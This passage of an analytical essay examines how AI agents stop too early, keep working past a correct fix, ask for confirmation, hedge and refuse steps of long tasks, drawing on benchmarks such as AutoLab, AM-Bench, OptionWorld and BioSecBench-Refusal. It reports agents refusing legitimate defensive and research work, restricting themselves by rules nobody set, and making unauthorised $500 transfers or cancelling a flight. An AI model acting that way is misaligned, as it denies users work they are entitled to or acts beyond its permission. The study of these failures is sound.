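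A harness can go further by not letting a run end until the agent presents evidence that the task is complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests such a rule on 24 tasks, with some runs starting from a finished state and others from an unfinished state that the agent could still repair. Of the 66 runs that started unfinished, 40 ended prematurely under an ordinary controller and none did under the evidence rule. Yet the number of properly completed runs, counting both starting states, rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132. Either many of the agents that the rule kept from stopping never finished, or the rule also blocked agents whose work was already complete.

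### Larger tasks

Early stopping accounts for a larger share of failures as tasks grow. *SkillHorizon* (2026) covers 5,250 runs at five workload sizes and analyzes stopping in those where the agent submitted a final answer that failed. In the 64K band, 2.4% of these answers came from agents that had done less than a quarter of the work and had more than half of their allowance left. In the 1M band, about half did.

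This could happen even if agents are no more inclined to quit when a task is large. If an agent quits at a constant rate, as in the simple model above, and its allowance grows with the task, it does the same average amount of work before quitting whatever the task's size. On a larger task it therefore leaves more undone and more of its allowance unused, and a quitting rate that has little effect on short tasks can make most attempts at a long one fail. The bands also contain different tasks, so size is not the only difference between them.

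### AutoLab

Most of these tasks can be finished, but in AutoLab, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the agent can nearly always do a little better. Each of the 36 tasks starts from a program or model that works but performs poorly, and the agent has two to twelve hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, such as sorting or encryption, ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve speeding up code for graphics processors. The agent can run a test script as often as it likes, and a hidden evaluation sets the final score.

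On tasks where the aim is speed, the score compares the agent's running time m with the baseline time B and the time R of a reference solution written by a person:

score = ½ × log(B/m) / log(B/R)

The score cannot go below 0 or above 1. Matching the baseline earns 0 and matching the reference earns 0.5. A score of 1 requires the square of the reference's speed-up, so if the reference is 7.5 times as fast as the baseline, the agent must be about 56 times as fast. Tasks with a bounded measure, such as accuracy, are mostly scored linearly from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the reference, so the same score can represent quite different achievements on different tasks.

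Xu and colleagues tested 17 models, all from before the summer of 2026, three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, and took a median of 57 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50 and a median of 12 steps. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and Grok 4.20 0.35, which the researchers attribute mainly to submitting too early rather than to a lack of ability. Some agents also ended their runs long before the time limit in MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark of long machine-learning tasks built from Kaggle competitions.

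One of the tasks gives the agent two hours to speed up attention, the central calculation in most language models, on a single processor thread. The baseline takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution 100. In its best run, Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of changing the program and measuring the result, over about 40 minutes. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached between 50 and 80 milliseconds and then failed to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its time reasoning, ran out of budget, and left behind a version that was not its best. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once before it stopped.

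Xu and colleagues describe the progress of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 on this task as minimal, but the published scores suggest more progress. GPT-5.4's best run scored 0.52 and Grok 4.20's scored 0.44, which by the formula correspond to about 92 and 127 milliseconds. GPT-5.4 slightly beat the human reference and Grok came close to it. These agents may have stopped because the result already looked good. That is sensible on most programming jobs, but here it would have kept them from improving their scores further.

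Opus 4.6 won even though it reached its best time with about two-thirds of its time budget left. DeepSeek V4 Pro used its whole budget and did worse. Opus did more to measure its results and act on them.

### The runs that scored zero

The 11 main models made 1,188 runs, of which 302 scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all 302 and sorted them into four groups:

- Timeout or context exhaustion. The agent never submitted a final solution, often because it kept revising or reasoned for too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus failed mostly in this way. On one puzzle, Kimi K2.6 ran out of time in all three attempts after between 2 and 11 steps.
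- Capability gap. The agent submitted something that earned no credit. This group includes wrong answers, missing files and early give-ups with no improvement over the baseline.
- Instruction violation. The solution broke an explicit rule, for instance by using a forbidden function. Gemini 3.1 Pro had five such cases and GLM-5 had four, and a single graphics-processor task accounted for half of all violations.
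- Other causes, such as server errors and crashes that had nothing to do with the agent.

These groups don't show how many of the zeros came from quitting. Xu and colleagues put giving up early, which METR would usually call spurious, in the same group as a wrong answer, so what they call a capability gap is partly a difference in how readily the models quit. The analysis also leaves out every early stop that earned some credit, such as GPT-5.4's run on the attention task. Early stopping could therefore lower GPT-5.4's scores considerably without producing many zeros.

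### Three harnesses

Xu and colleagues also ran four of the models in different harnesses on the 25 software and puzzle tasks. They compared their default, Terminus-2, which gives the agent a single command-line session, with pi-mono, a lightweight harness, and mini-swe-agent, a harness designed for making small changes to code. Models tended to submit too early in mini-swe-agent, so the researchers rewrote its prompt to instruct the model not to submit at the first passing result, and to keep optimising until it reached the reference or had spent a meaningful part of its budget.

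In the table, the Terminus-2 scores for the 25 tasks are derived from the published category averages, and the last column is the difference between the modified mini-swe-agent and Terminus-2.

| Model | pi-mono | Terminus-2 | mini-swe-agent, modified prompt | Change from Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 | +0.13 |
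| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.64 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 | -0.03 |

The three models that gained were the ones that did badly in pi-mono. Xu and colleagues infer that repeated trial and error lets such models recover what a stronger reasoner gets right in one pass, which would explain why GPT-5.4 gained nothing. The extra work raised the cost of a Kimi K2.6 run from about $0.40 in pi-mono to $2.05 in the modified mini-swe-agent. Persistence was cheap for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reached its 0.54 for about 7 cents a run.

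### Whether persistence predicts success

Xu and colleagues conclude that the strongest predictor of success is an agent's persistence in measuring and revising its work, rather than the quality of its first attempt. Their main evidence is that models with higher average scores also took more steps and ran longer. They report neither a correlation coefficient nor a measure of first-attempt quality, so they have not shown that persistence predicts success better than first-attempt quality does.

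Some of the results fit the claim poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with about a fifth as many steps as Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus often worked until their time ran out but averaged only 0.38 and 0.27. The claim is more plausible if persistence means repeated, measured attempts rather than time spent, but Gemini remains an exception. Opus was far ahead of most other models in both score and steps, so it may account for much of the correlation.

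The causation may also run from skill to persistence. A more capable model finds more changes worth trying, and each one that works may suggest another. A weaker model may run out of ideas and stop, losing little by doing so. This would produce the pattern that Xu and colleagues observed even if both models were equally willing to continue. The number of steps does not show whether a model stopped out of habit or because it had no good next step.

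AutoLab's design was also likely to favour persistence, because its tasks demand repeated experiments, give partial credit for every improvement and come with a script that measures progress. Persistence may help less on tasks without such a script.

The harness comparison is stronger evidence because it keeps the model fixed. Three of the four models gained between 0.13 and 0.20 points with the modified mini-swe-agent, a large gain on a benchmark where the second-best score is 0.50. However, the harnesses differ in more than their instructions about stopping. The comparison does not include mini-swe-agent with its original prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness.

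GPT-5.4 is the hardest case for the claim. It is one of the two main examples of premature stopping, but the harness that discouraged early submission did not raise its score, and GPT-5.4 did best in the harness where the other three models did worst. The prompt may not have made it work for longer, or the extra rounds may have helped little. In the second case, early stopping is not a good explanation of its low rank.

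The results suggest only that more rounds of work probably help many models on tasks where an agent can measure its own progress, and the size of the benefit varies widely between models. It remains unclear whether persistence matters more than skill. A more direct test is to prevent an agent from ending its run and compare it with the same agent when it is free to stop, as researchers have done with PaperBench and PushBench.

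### Working past the solution

Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing after the task is done. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) ran five models on tasks from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real software faults. They saved the code after every step and later tested each version against the official checks, which the agent never saw. Among runs that reached a correct fix, the agent's first edit to the program was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

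In the main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the agent's first correct fix. The newer commercial models also kept working. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a correct fix at a median of step 9 and continued for another 10 steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for 6. Tests and other checks made up about half to two-thirds of the extra steps.

Most of this work did no harm, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong answer. Stopping at the first correct version would have prevented these failures, but an agent cannot follow that rule because it has no access to the official checks and must rely on its own evidence. Without some of the extra steps, it would sometimes submit a fix that only looked right.

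Stopping too early and stopping too late can thus have the same cause, a poor estimate of whether the work is done. An agent made more persistent without a better estimate would abandon fewer unfinished tasks, but would spend longer on finished ones and occasionally spoil them. The spoiled work does little harm in these data, but it may do more where an action is hard to reverse, as in the terminal benchmark's games.

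### Tasks that consist of waiting

Some tasks require an agent to persist by waiting. A person might ask an agent to report when a share price passes $300 or when a colleague posts a design, and the agent can't make either event happen sooner. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, built 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email client and a stock-trading site. Events occur on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does, and each task lasts ten minutes by default.

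In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. An agent that reports success just before the deadline in the hope of being right fails these tasks. An agent that never reported anything would pass all of them, so they require almost no skill, and a failure is almost entirely evidence about the agent's disposition.

The researchers gave each of three models two ways to wait. A sleep tool paused the agent for as many seconds as it chose, and then the agent had to look at the page and decide again whether to continue. The other tool, wait_for, compared the page with its earlier state once a second and consulted the model only when something new appeared. With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the tasks in which no event occurred. GPT-5.4 with wait_for, and the other two models with either tool, passed between 95% and 100%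 of these tasks.

In the failed runs, GPT-5.4 gave up too soon. In one, the user had asked it to watch for a chat in which a particular person mentioned them, and it stopped watching and reported that it had found none. The report was honest, so this was not a false completion. Each time the sleep tool returned control, the model had another chance to quit. With wait_for, the harness did the waiting, which removed most of those chances, and the model almost never gave up. There were about six failures with sleep and at most one with wait_for, but this comes from a single set of 20 tasks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

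Each time a waiting agent checks a page, it also adds to the cost of the task. With GPT-5.4, the median task cost $1.17 with the sleep tool and $0.23 with wait_for. When Maldaner and colleagues lengthened the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median costs rose to $4.65 and $0.48, and the agent passed 56 of the 100 tasks with the sleep tool and 69 with wait_for. Telling an agent to keep working on such a task would be poor advice, since extra activity adds cost and chances to make a mistake.

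## Asking for confirmation and hedging

Confirmation-seeking means pausing to ask a person for approval or information. Hedging means delivering options, caveats, or a partial or easier version of the task instead of a committed result. Both habits suit conversation better than unattended runs, where either can keep the agent from finishing a task it could have completed.

The billing agent described earlier shows how asking for confirmation and hedging differ from early stopping and refusal. Suppose it cannot tell from the code whether the company books a refund in the month the customer claims it or the month the money goes out. If it messages the accountant and waits, it is asking for confirmation. If it delivers two sets of totals, one for each rule, it is hedging. If it repairs the months it understands and ends the run with five hours left, it has stopped early. If it declines to touch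 financial records, it has refused.

An agent that asks a question would resume if someone answered, so the question's effect on the run depends on whether anyone is there to reply. An agent that hedges still delivers some result and may use its whole budget, so hedging does not necessarily mean stopping early.

### When a question pays

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of interrupting someone to ask. Guessing costs p × L on average, so asking pays when

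p × L > c

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the same principle in words in *LHAW*, a study of agents working from incomplete instructions. They list three parts of c: the person's broken concentration, the delay until the reply, and the trust the agent loses by asking too much. They leave the combined calculation to future work.

Suppose the billing agent is 90% sure how the company dates refunds, so its chance of being wrong is p = 0.1. A wrong guess would lead to an hour of rework, and a question would take five minutes of the accountant's time. Guessing would take up 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, one more than asking, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, guessing would take up only three minutes on average, so it should guess despite its remaining doubt. The break-even point is p = 5/60, or about 8%. The agent can often lower p by itself. If two minutes of reading old invoices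 would settle the matter, it should read them instead of guessing or asking.

If nobody is there to answer, the question ends the run, and c becomes the time needed for the rest of the task, which is 300 minutes in the billing example. The agent should guess, since the expected loss from guessing is only 6 minutes. At p = 0.1, stopping to ask would make sense only if a wrong guess lost more than 3,000 minutes. If a wrong guess can only spoil the task, L is about equal to c, and guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Stopping is still correct when a mistake would do damage beyond the task, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts.

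An agent that asks whenever its doubt exceeds 8% can therefore save time for a user who is there to answer, yet fail every unattended evaluation task on which it has that much doubt. An agent that never asks may do well in the evaluation but then make serious mistakes in deployment by guessing when the user would gladly have answered.

Between these extremes, c depends on how the agent asks. If the accountant takes two hours to reply and the agent sits idle, c is far too high to justify asking. If the agent works on other months while it waits, c is again close to five minutes. An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which lowers L because a reader can find and reverse the choice.

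### How often agents ask, and how often people want them to

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a separate sample of completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to obtain missing passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Claude assigned these reasons.

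By the rule above, asking for a missing password is nearly always worthwhile, because the agent cannot guess it. Asking the user to choose between approaches is harder to judge. If either approach would have satisfied the user, L is small and the question was probably unnecessary, but the data do not show how often this happened. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the counts.

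The study also contains indirect evidence of how much consultation people want. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users switched this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to prefer to watch the work and interrupt when needed rather than approve every step. However, the approval prompts come from the harness, so turning them off is weak evidence that users want the model itself to ask fewer questions. In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these.

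Two benchmarks have tested more directly what happens when instructions are incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (for example, which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may touch) are ambiguous or missing. Five models were tested in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Graders applied the complete version's rules to every run, including rules the agent could not see.

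Huang and colleagues also estimated how answers to the agents' questions would have affected results. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task.

| Instructions | Success with no replies | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
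| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates probably overstate how much success asking recovers, because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information. Even under this assumption, most of the lost success is not recovered, mainly because the agents seldom asked. In three of the harnesses, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. When the goal was missing, a guess was wrong most of the time, so asking would have been worth almost any disruption to the user, but the estimate implies that agents asked in only about a third of these runs.

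They asked least when the constraints were missing, in roughly 4% of runs by the same arithmetic. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a hidden constraint. Where nothing in the instructions looked incomplete, an agent's own estimate of p was presumably close to zero, so the rule for asking would not have led it to question the user, whose answers could have kept it within the constraints.

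The comparison between harnesses shows that unattended testing penalises agents for asking. When no one replied, agents in NullClaw succeeded 2.3 percentage points less often than agents in Codex, OpenAI's harness. With estimated replies, they succeeded 6.4 points more often.

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI tested agents that could ask questions and get answers. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted one or two pieces of information from each, and kept 285 of the resulting versions. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. A version counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

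On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 42% of task versions without a question tool and 74% with one, asking in 97% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of runs and improved from 47% to 78%. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve. The asking rate depends heavily on the kind of task, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. The rates are also much higher than in AM-Bench, perhaps because agents ask more when they have a dedicated question tool.

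Asking more questions did not mean asking better ones. A language model judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any question, and too few questions in 21%. Instructing the agent to ask less often would therefore fix only the needless questions.

The agents responded to what they were told about the downsides of asking. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user on the MCP-Atlas tasks and counted its questions over 300 runs. The gain in the table is how much the agent's average partial score rose when it had a question tool, compared with when it had none.

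| Description of the user | Questions | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, while increasing it from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. The agent apparently asked many of its most useful questions even when the prompt discouraged asking, and the extra questions under the most encouraging prompt helped little. Adding a short note that the user was very busy cut the number of questions by a third, so an evaluator can easily test whether asking for confirmation is hurting an agent's performance.

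Prompting may not be enough to teach an agent which questions to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that with prompting alone, their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer, which rewards useful questions. The second, given at the end of the exchange, is positive or negative depending on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. These agents ask only when they expect the answer both to reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve their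 next actions.

### Restrictions that nobody imposed

An agent can also hold back without asking anyone, by following a rule that does not exist. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems as long-term personal assistants in eight simulated households and workplaces. Each simulation lasts 60 days and contains 24 problems that the assistant has to discover, such as an insurer demanding a premium that bank records show as paid. The assistant may read records, contact the people involved and ask the user to authorise a commitment. It succeeds if it resolves the problem or keeps the user's options open before a deadline. Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

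Zhang and colleagues classified the main cause of 1,936 failures, using labels that language models proposed and people checked. In 30.2% the assistant had not gathered or combined the facts it needed, and in 21.3% it failed to take or adjust an available action. In another 18.9% it restricted itself, meaning it waited, refused or limited its work because of a condition that was not in the task. The records were too unclear to identify a cause in 21.3%, so the true share of self-restriction could be higher.

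In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max asked for a rent review on day 19, and the system rejected the request because the evidence did not match the procedure. The model guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry." On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived, although the rejection had not required one. The harness started a new conversation each day and carried over the model's notes, where a guess written as an instruction looks the same as a real rule.

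Self-restriction caused 29.8% of Qwen's classified failures, 23.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 22.3% for Grok 4.6, 20.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra ran in a different harness, which may partly explain its low figure. These failures make up about 11% of all 3,456 attempts. Removing every invented restriction would therefore have raised the average success rate by at most about 11 points, not counting any cases among the unclear ones, and by less if some attempts had then failed for another reason.

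To test whether a false restriction alone could stop an agent, the researchers gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, a note wrongly stating that it must not contact anyone about a problem. They tested each version of the note in ten trials at each of six points in the simulations. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, in 8 of 60 with a reworded note that meant the same thing, and in all 60 with a note corrected to say that inquiries were allowed but commitments were not. In 360 control trials with genuine bans on contact, the model never broke one.

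The model could therefore make the inquiry, but one mistaken sentence stopped it. The researchers wrote that sentence themselves and counted inquiries rather than solved problems, so the experiment does not show how often models write such notes or how many tasks correcting them would save. In a related test, they prompted stalled assistants to consider following up, retrying or trying another approach. This restarted work in two of six attempts, and one of those two finished five days after the deadline.

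### Hedging and abstention

The simplest hedge is to abstain, by answering "I don't know" instead of giving a doubtful answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models teaches them not to, and proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1-t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If p is again the chance of being wrong, the expected score for answering is

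(1 - p) - p × t/(1-t)

which is above zero only when the model's confidence, 1 - p, exceeds t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 - 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With no penalty, t is 0, and a guess has an expected score of 0.05 even at 5% confidence, while abstaining scores 0.

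The rule for abstaining is the same as the rule for asking, but it applies when nobody will reply. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability that a guess is wrong and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. It also gives up the point that the guess might have earned, so c is 1 - p on average.

The paper proves that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is of its answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined score this way, including SWE-bench, where a repair counts only if it passes the tests. This scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. Training on such scores should therefore make models commit to doubtful results and ask less, and it gives an agent no reason to admit that a result is doubtful. This may be one source of the false completions described earlier, since honestly reporting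 a failure scores no better than claiming success.

The proof establishes which answer scores best, but not how far training moves a model toward that answer. Conversational training probably encourages hedging instead, because people often like caveats and options. An agent trained in both ways could well hedge in a report that a person will read but guess confidently on a task that a program will check.

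Several training methods penalize wrong answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Each of these models suits only one level of risk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model report its confidence with each answer, and whoever uses the answer discards it if the confidence is below their own threshold. The training reward is 2 × confidence - confidence² for a correct answer and -confidence² for a wrong one. A model whose answers are right 60% of the time therefore earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.2 if it claims certainty. A numerical confidence is a more useful hedge than a general warning because the reader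 can act on it.

### Where the abstention rule fails

The rule suits single questions, where an abstention scores zero. On longer work, a hedged result may still earn partial credit. Suppose a task has four equal parts, and the agent is certain of three parts and 60% confident in the fourth. It can guess at the fourth part or leave it out and say so. With t = 0.75, a wrong part loses three times as many points as a correct part earns.

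| Scoring | Guess the fourth part | Flag it as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, no penalty | 0.60 | 0 |
| Credit for each part, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Credit for each part, wrong parts penalised | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Partial credit alone does not make hedging the best choice, but with it, admitting a gap lowers the score by 0.15 instead of 0.60. If wrong parts also lose points, flagging the gap scores higher than guessing. The accountant in the billing example would probably prefer eleven correct months and a warning about March to twelve confident totals with one wrong, even though the checking script gives both a zero.

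All-or-nothing scoring produces much lower results than partial credit on real benchmarks, because it gives no credit for partly completed tasks. Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 fully solved 33.8% of the incomplete versions of tasks set in a simulated software company in at least one of three attempts, while its average partial score was 66.0%.

Multi-step work also departs from the rule because an agent's confidence can change during the run. An agent that is 60% confident and has hours left can run another test, whereas a model taking an exam must answer or abstain. If an hour of checking would raise the agent's confidence to 90%, its expected score at t = 0.75 would rise from -0.6 to 0.9 - 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Abstaining before that check would be premature, which makes this kind of needless hedge a form of early stopping.

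Small doubts also accumulate over many steps. An agent that is 95% sure of each of 20 independent steps has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. Its confidence would pass a 75% threshold at every step but fall far below it for the task as a whole. But most wrong steps do little harm if a test will reveal them. An agent therefore does better to be cautious mainly about steps that nothing later will check and about the final claim that the work is done.

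### What developers tell their models

The published rules of the two largest American developers support asking in principle but discourage asking by reflex. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate." Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who asks for a tidy desktop and loses all their files, a case where L is high. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that in agentic work it expects the model to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier version, lists a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, which gives an agent a way to proceed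 without hiding its guess.

Anthropic says in its autonomy study that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, rejects help given in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way." These passages leave the model to estimate p, L and c, and it often does not know c because it cannot tell from its input whether anyone is watching.

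The instructions in a harness can supply that fact, and can get it wrong. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept doing things he had not approved. When he asked why, the agent showed him what it presented as its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. According to the passage, the user is not watching and cannot answer, so asking permission "will block the work." The agent may have misreported this text, and one user's account doesn't show how often this happens. If the text is accurate, the harness instructed the model to assume that c was the rest of the task, when Milco was at his keyboard and could have answered a question in a few seconds.

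## Refusing one step of a longer task

Refusal means declining a task or a step on grounds of safety, ethics or supposed inability. In a chat, a refusal withholds one answer, which the user can often get by rephrasing the question. An agent working alone has no user to rephrase the request. If it declines step 12 of a 20-step task, the later steps usually can't go ahead, and the first eleven may have left changes incomplete. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models cancelled a flight before objecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller with no flight.

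### A chain of 20 steps

Suppose a task has n steps, and at each step the agent makes a fatal error with probability e and refuses with probability r. If these events are independent and any one of them ends the task, then

completion = ((1 - e) × (1 - r))^n

Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of error and a 5% chance of refusal at each step of a 20-step task. It gets through each step with probability 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, and completes the task 19% of the time. Without refusals, it would complete the task 54% of the time (0.97^20), nearly three times as often, even though its error rate at each step is the same. In a chat, the same refusal rate would leave one request in twenty unanswered.

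The formula treats every refusal as final. If refusals occurred at random, a harness that retried each refused step once would cut the refusal rate to 0.25% and raise completion to 52%. Some refusals vary from run to run, but others recur no matter how often the agent retries.

### Refusals cluster by task

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because a model that refuses one step of a task is likely to refuse others like it. In each row of the table, the average chance of refusal per step is 5% and the chance of error is 3%. The rows differ only in how the refusals are spread across tasks.

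| Where the agent refuses | Completed with refusals | Completed without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time at every step of every task | 19% | 54% |
| 25% of the time at every step of one task in five, never in the rest | 44% | 54% |
| Always in one task in twenty, never in the rest | 52% | 54% |

For a given average refusal rate, refusals lower the overall completion rate most when they are spread evenly, so 19% is the worst case. When refusals are concentrated, removing them raises the completion rate only slightly, but the entire gain comes from tasks the agent previously never finished.

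Real refusals are concentrated among requests with similar meanings. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems in an American security competition. Among the ten requests closest in meaning to each refused request, the models had refused 32.7%, compared with about 12% of requests overall.

The pattern is stronger in agents. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of the 39 hacking exercises in Cybench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. On 93 attempts at defensive questions, which required searching the records of a simulated break-in, Sol refused none and Fable 5 refused at some point in five. The kind of task evidently mattered far more than the number of steps.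 A model's average refusal rate on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how much more often it would complete a particular harmful task if it stopped refusing. On tasks that the model always refuses, completion would rise from zero to whatever its skill allows.

### Justified, over-cautious and mistaken refusals

A refusal is justified when carrying out the step would probably do more harm than good. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always accept practice targets, and judge everything else by context. Their borderline example is a user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks for a test of the login page on a staging site, where developers try out changes. Claude Code declined because it could not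 verify the claim, which is the right response to an impostor but would also turn away a real engineer.

Jones and colleagues also found that models relied heavily on the web address when deciding whether to refuse. When the researchers placed crude dummy servers behind real-looking addresses, three of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. When they instead inserted realistic vulnerable pages into real websites, Sonnet 4.5 never refused, and six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Agents investigated the target before refusing, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs.

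Over-cautious refusals block legitimate work. In the competition data, every request came from a defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack. The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a trick. The refusal figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals. They come from single exchanges with models from 2024, so they may not hold for current agents.

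*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested biology agents, in 16 combinations of model and harness, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Alarming words in the request apparently triggered the refusals, while the real hazards lay in files that a filter did not analyse.

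In one of the routine tasks, the agent has to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. Refusing looks over-cautious, but the case is borderline because the same techniques have harmful uses. Wintermute and colleagues claim only that refusing the routine tasks is stricter than the standards of the journals that published the work, not that an ideal agent would accept every one.

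An agent makes a mistaken claim of inability when it declines a step it could carry out. Such claims are hard to judge when tools are missing or broken. If an agent must verify a payment before sending it and the verification tool is missing, "I can't complete this" is mistaken only if the agent could verify the payment in another approved way. Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing when they should stop. Liu and colleagues report that, in a simulation, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verifier was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers.

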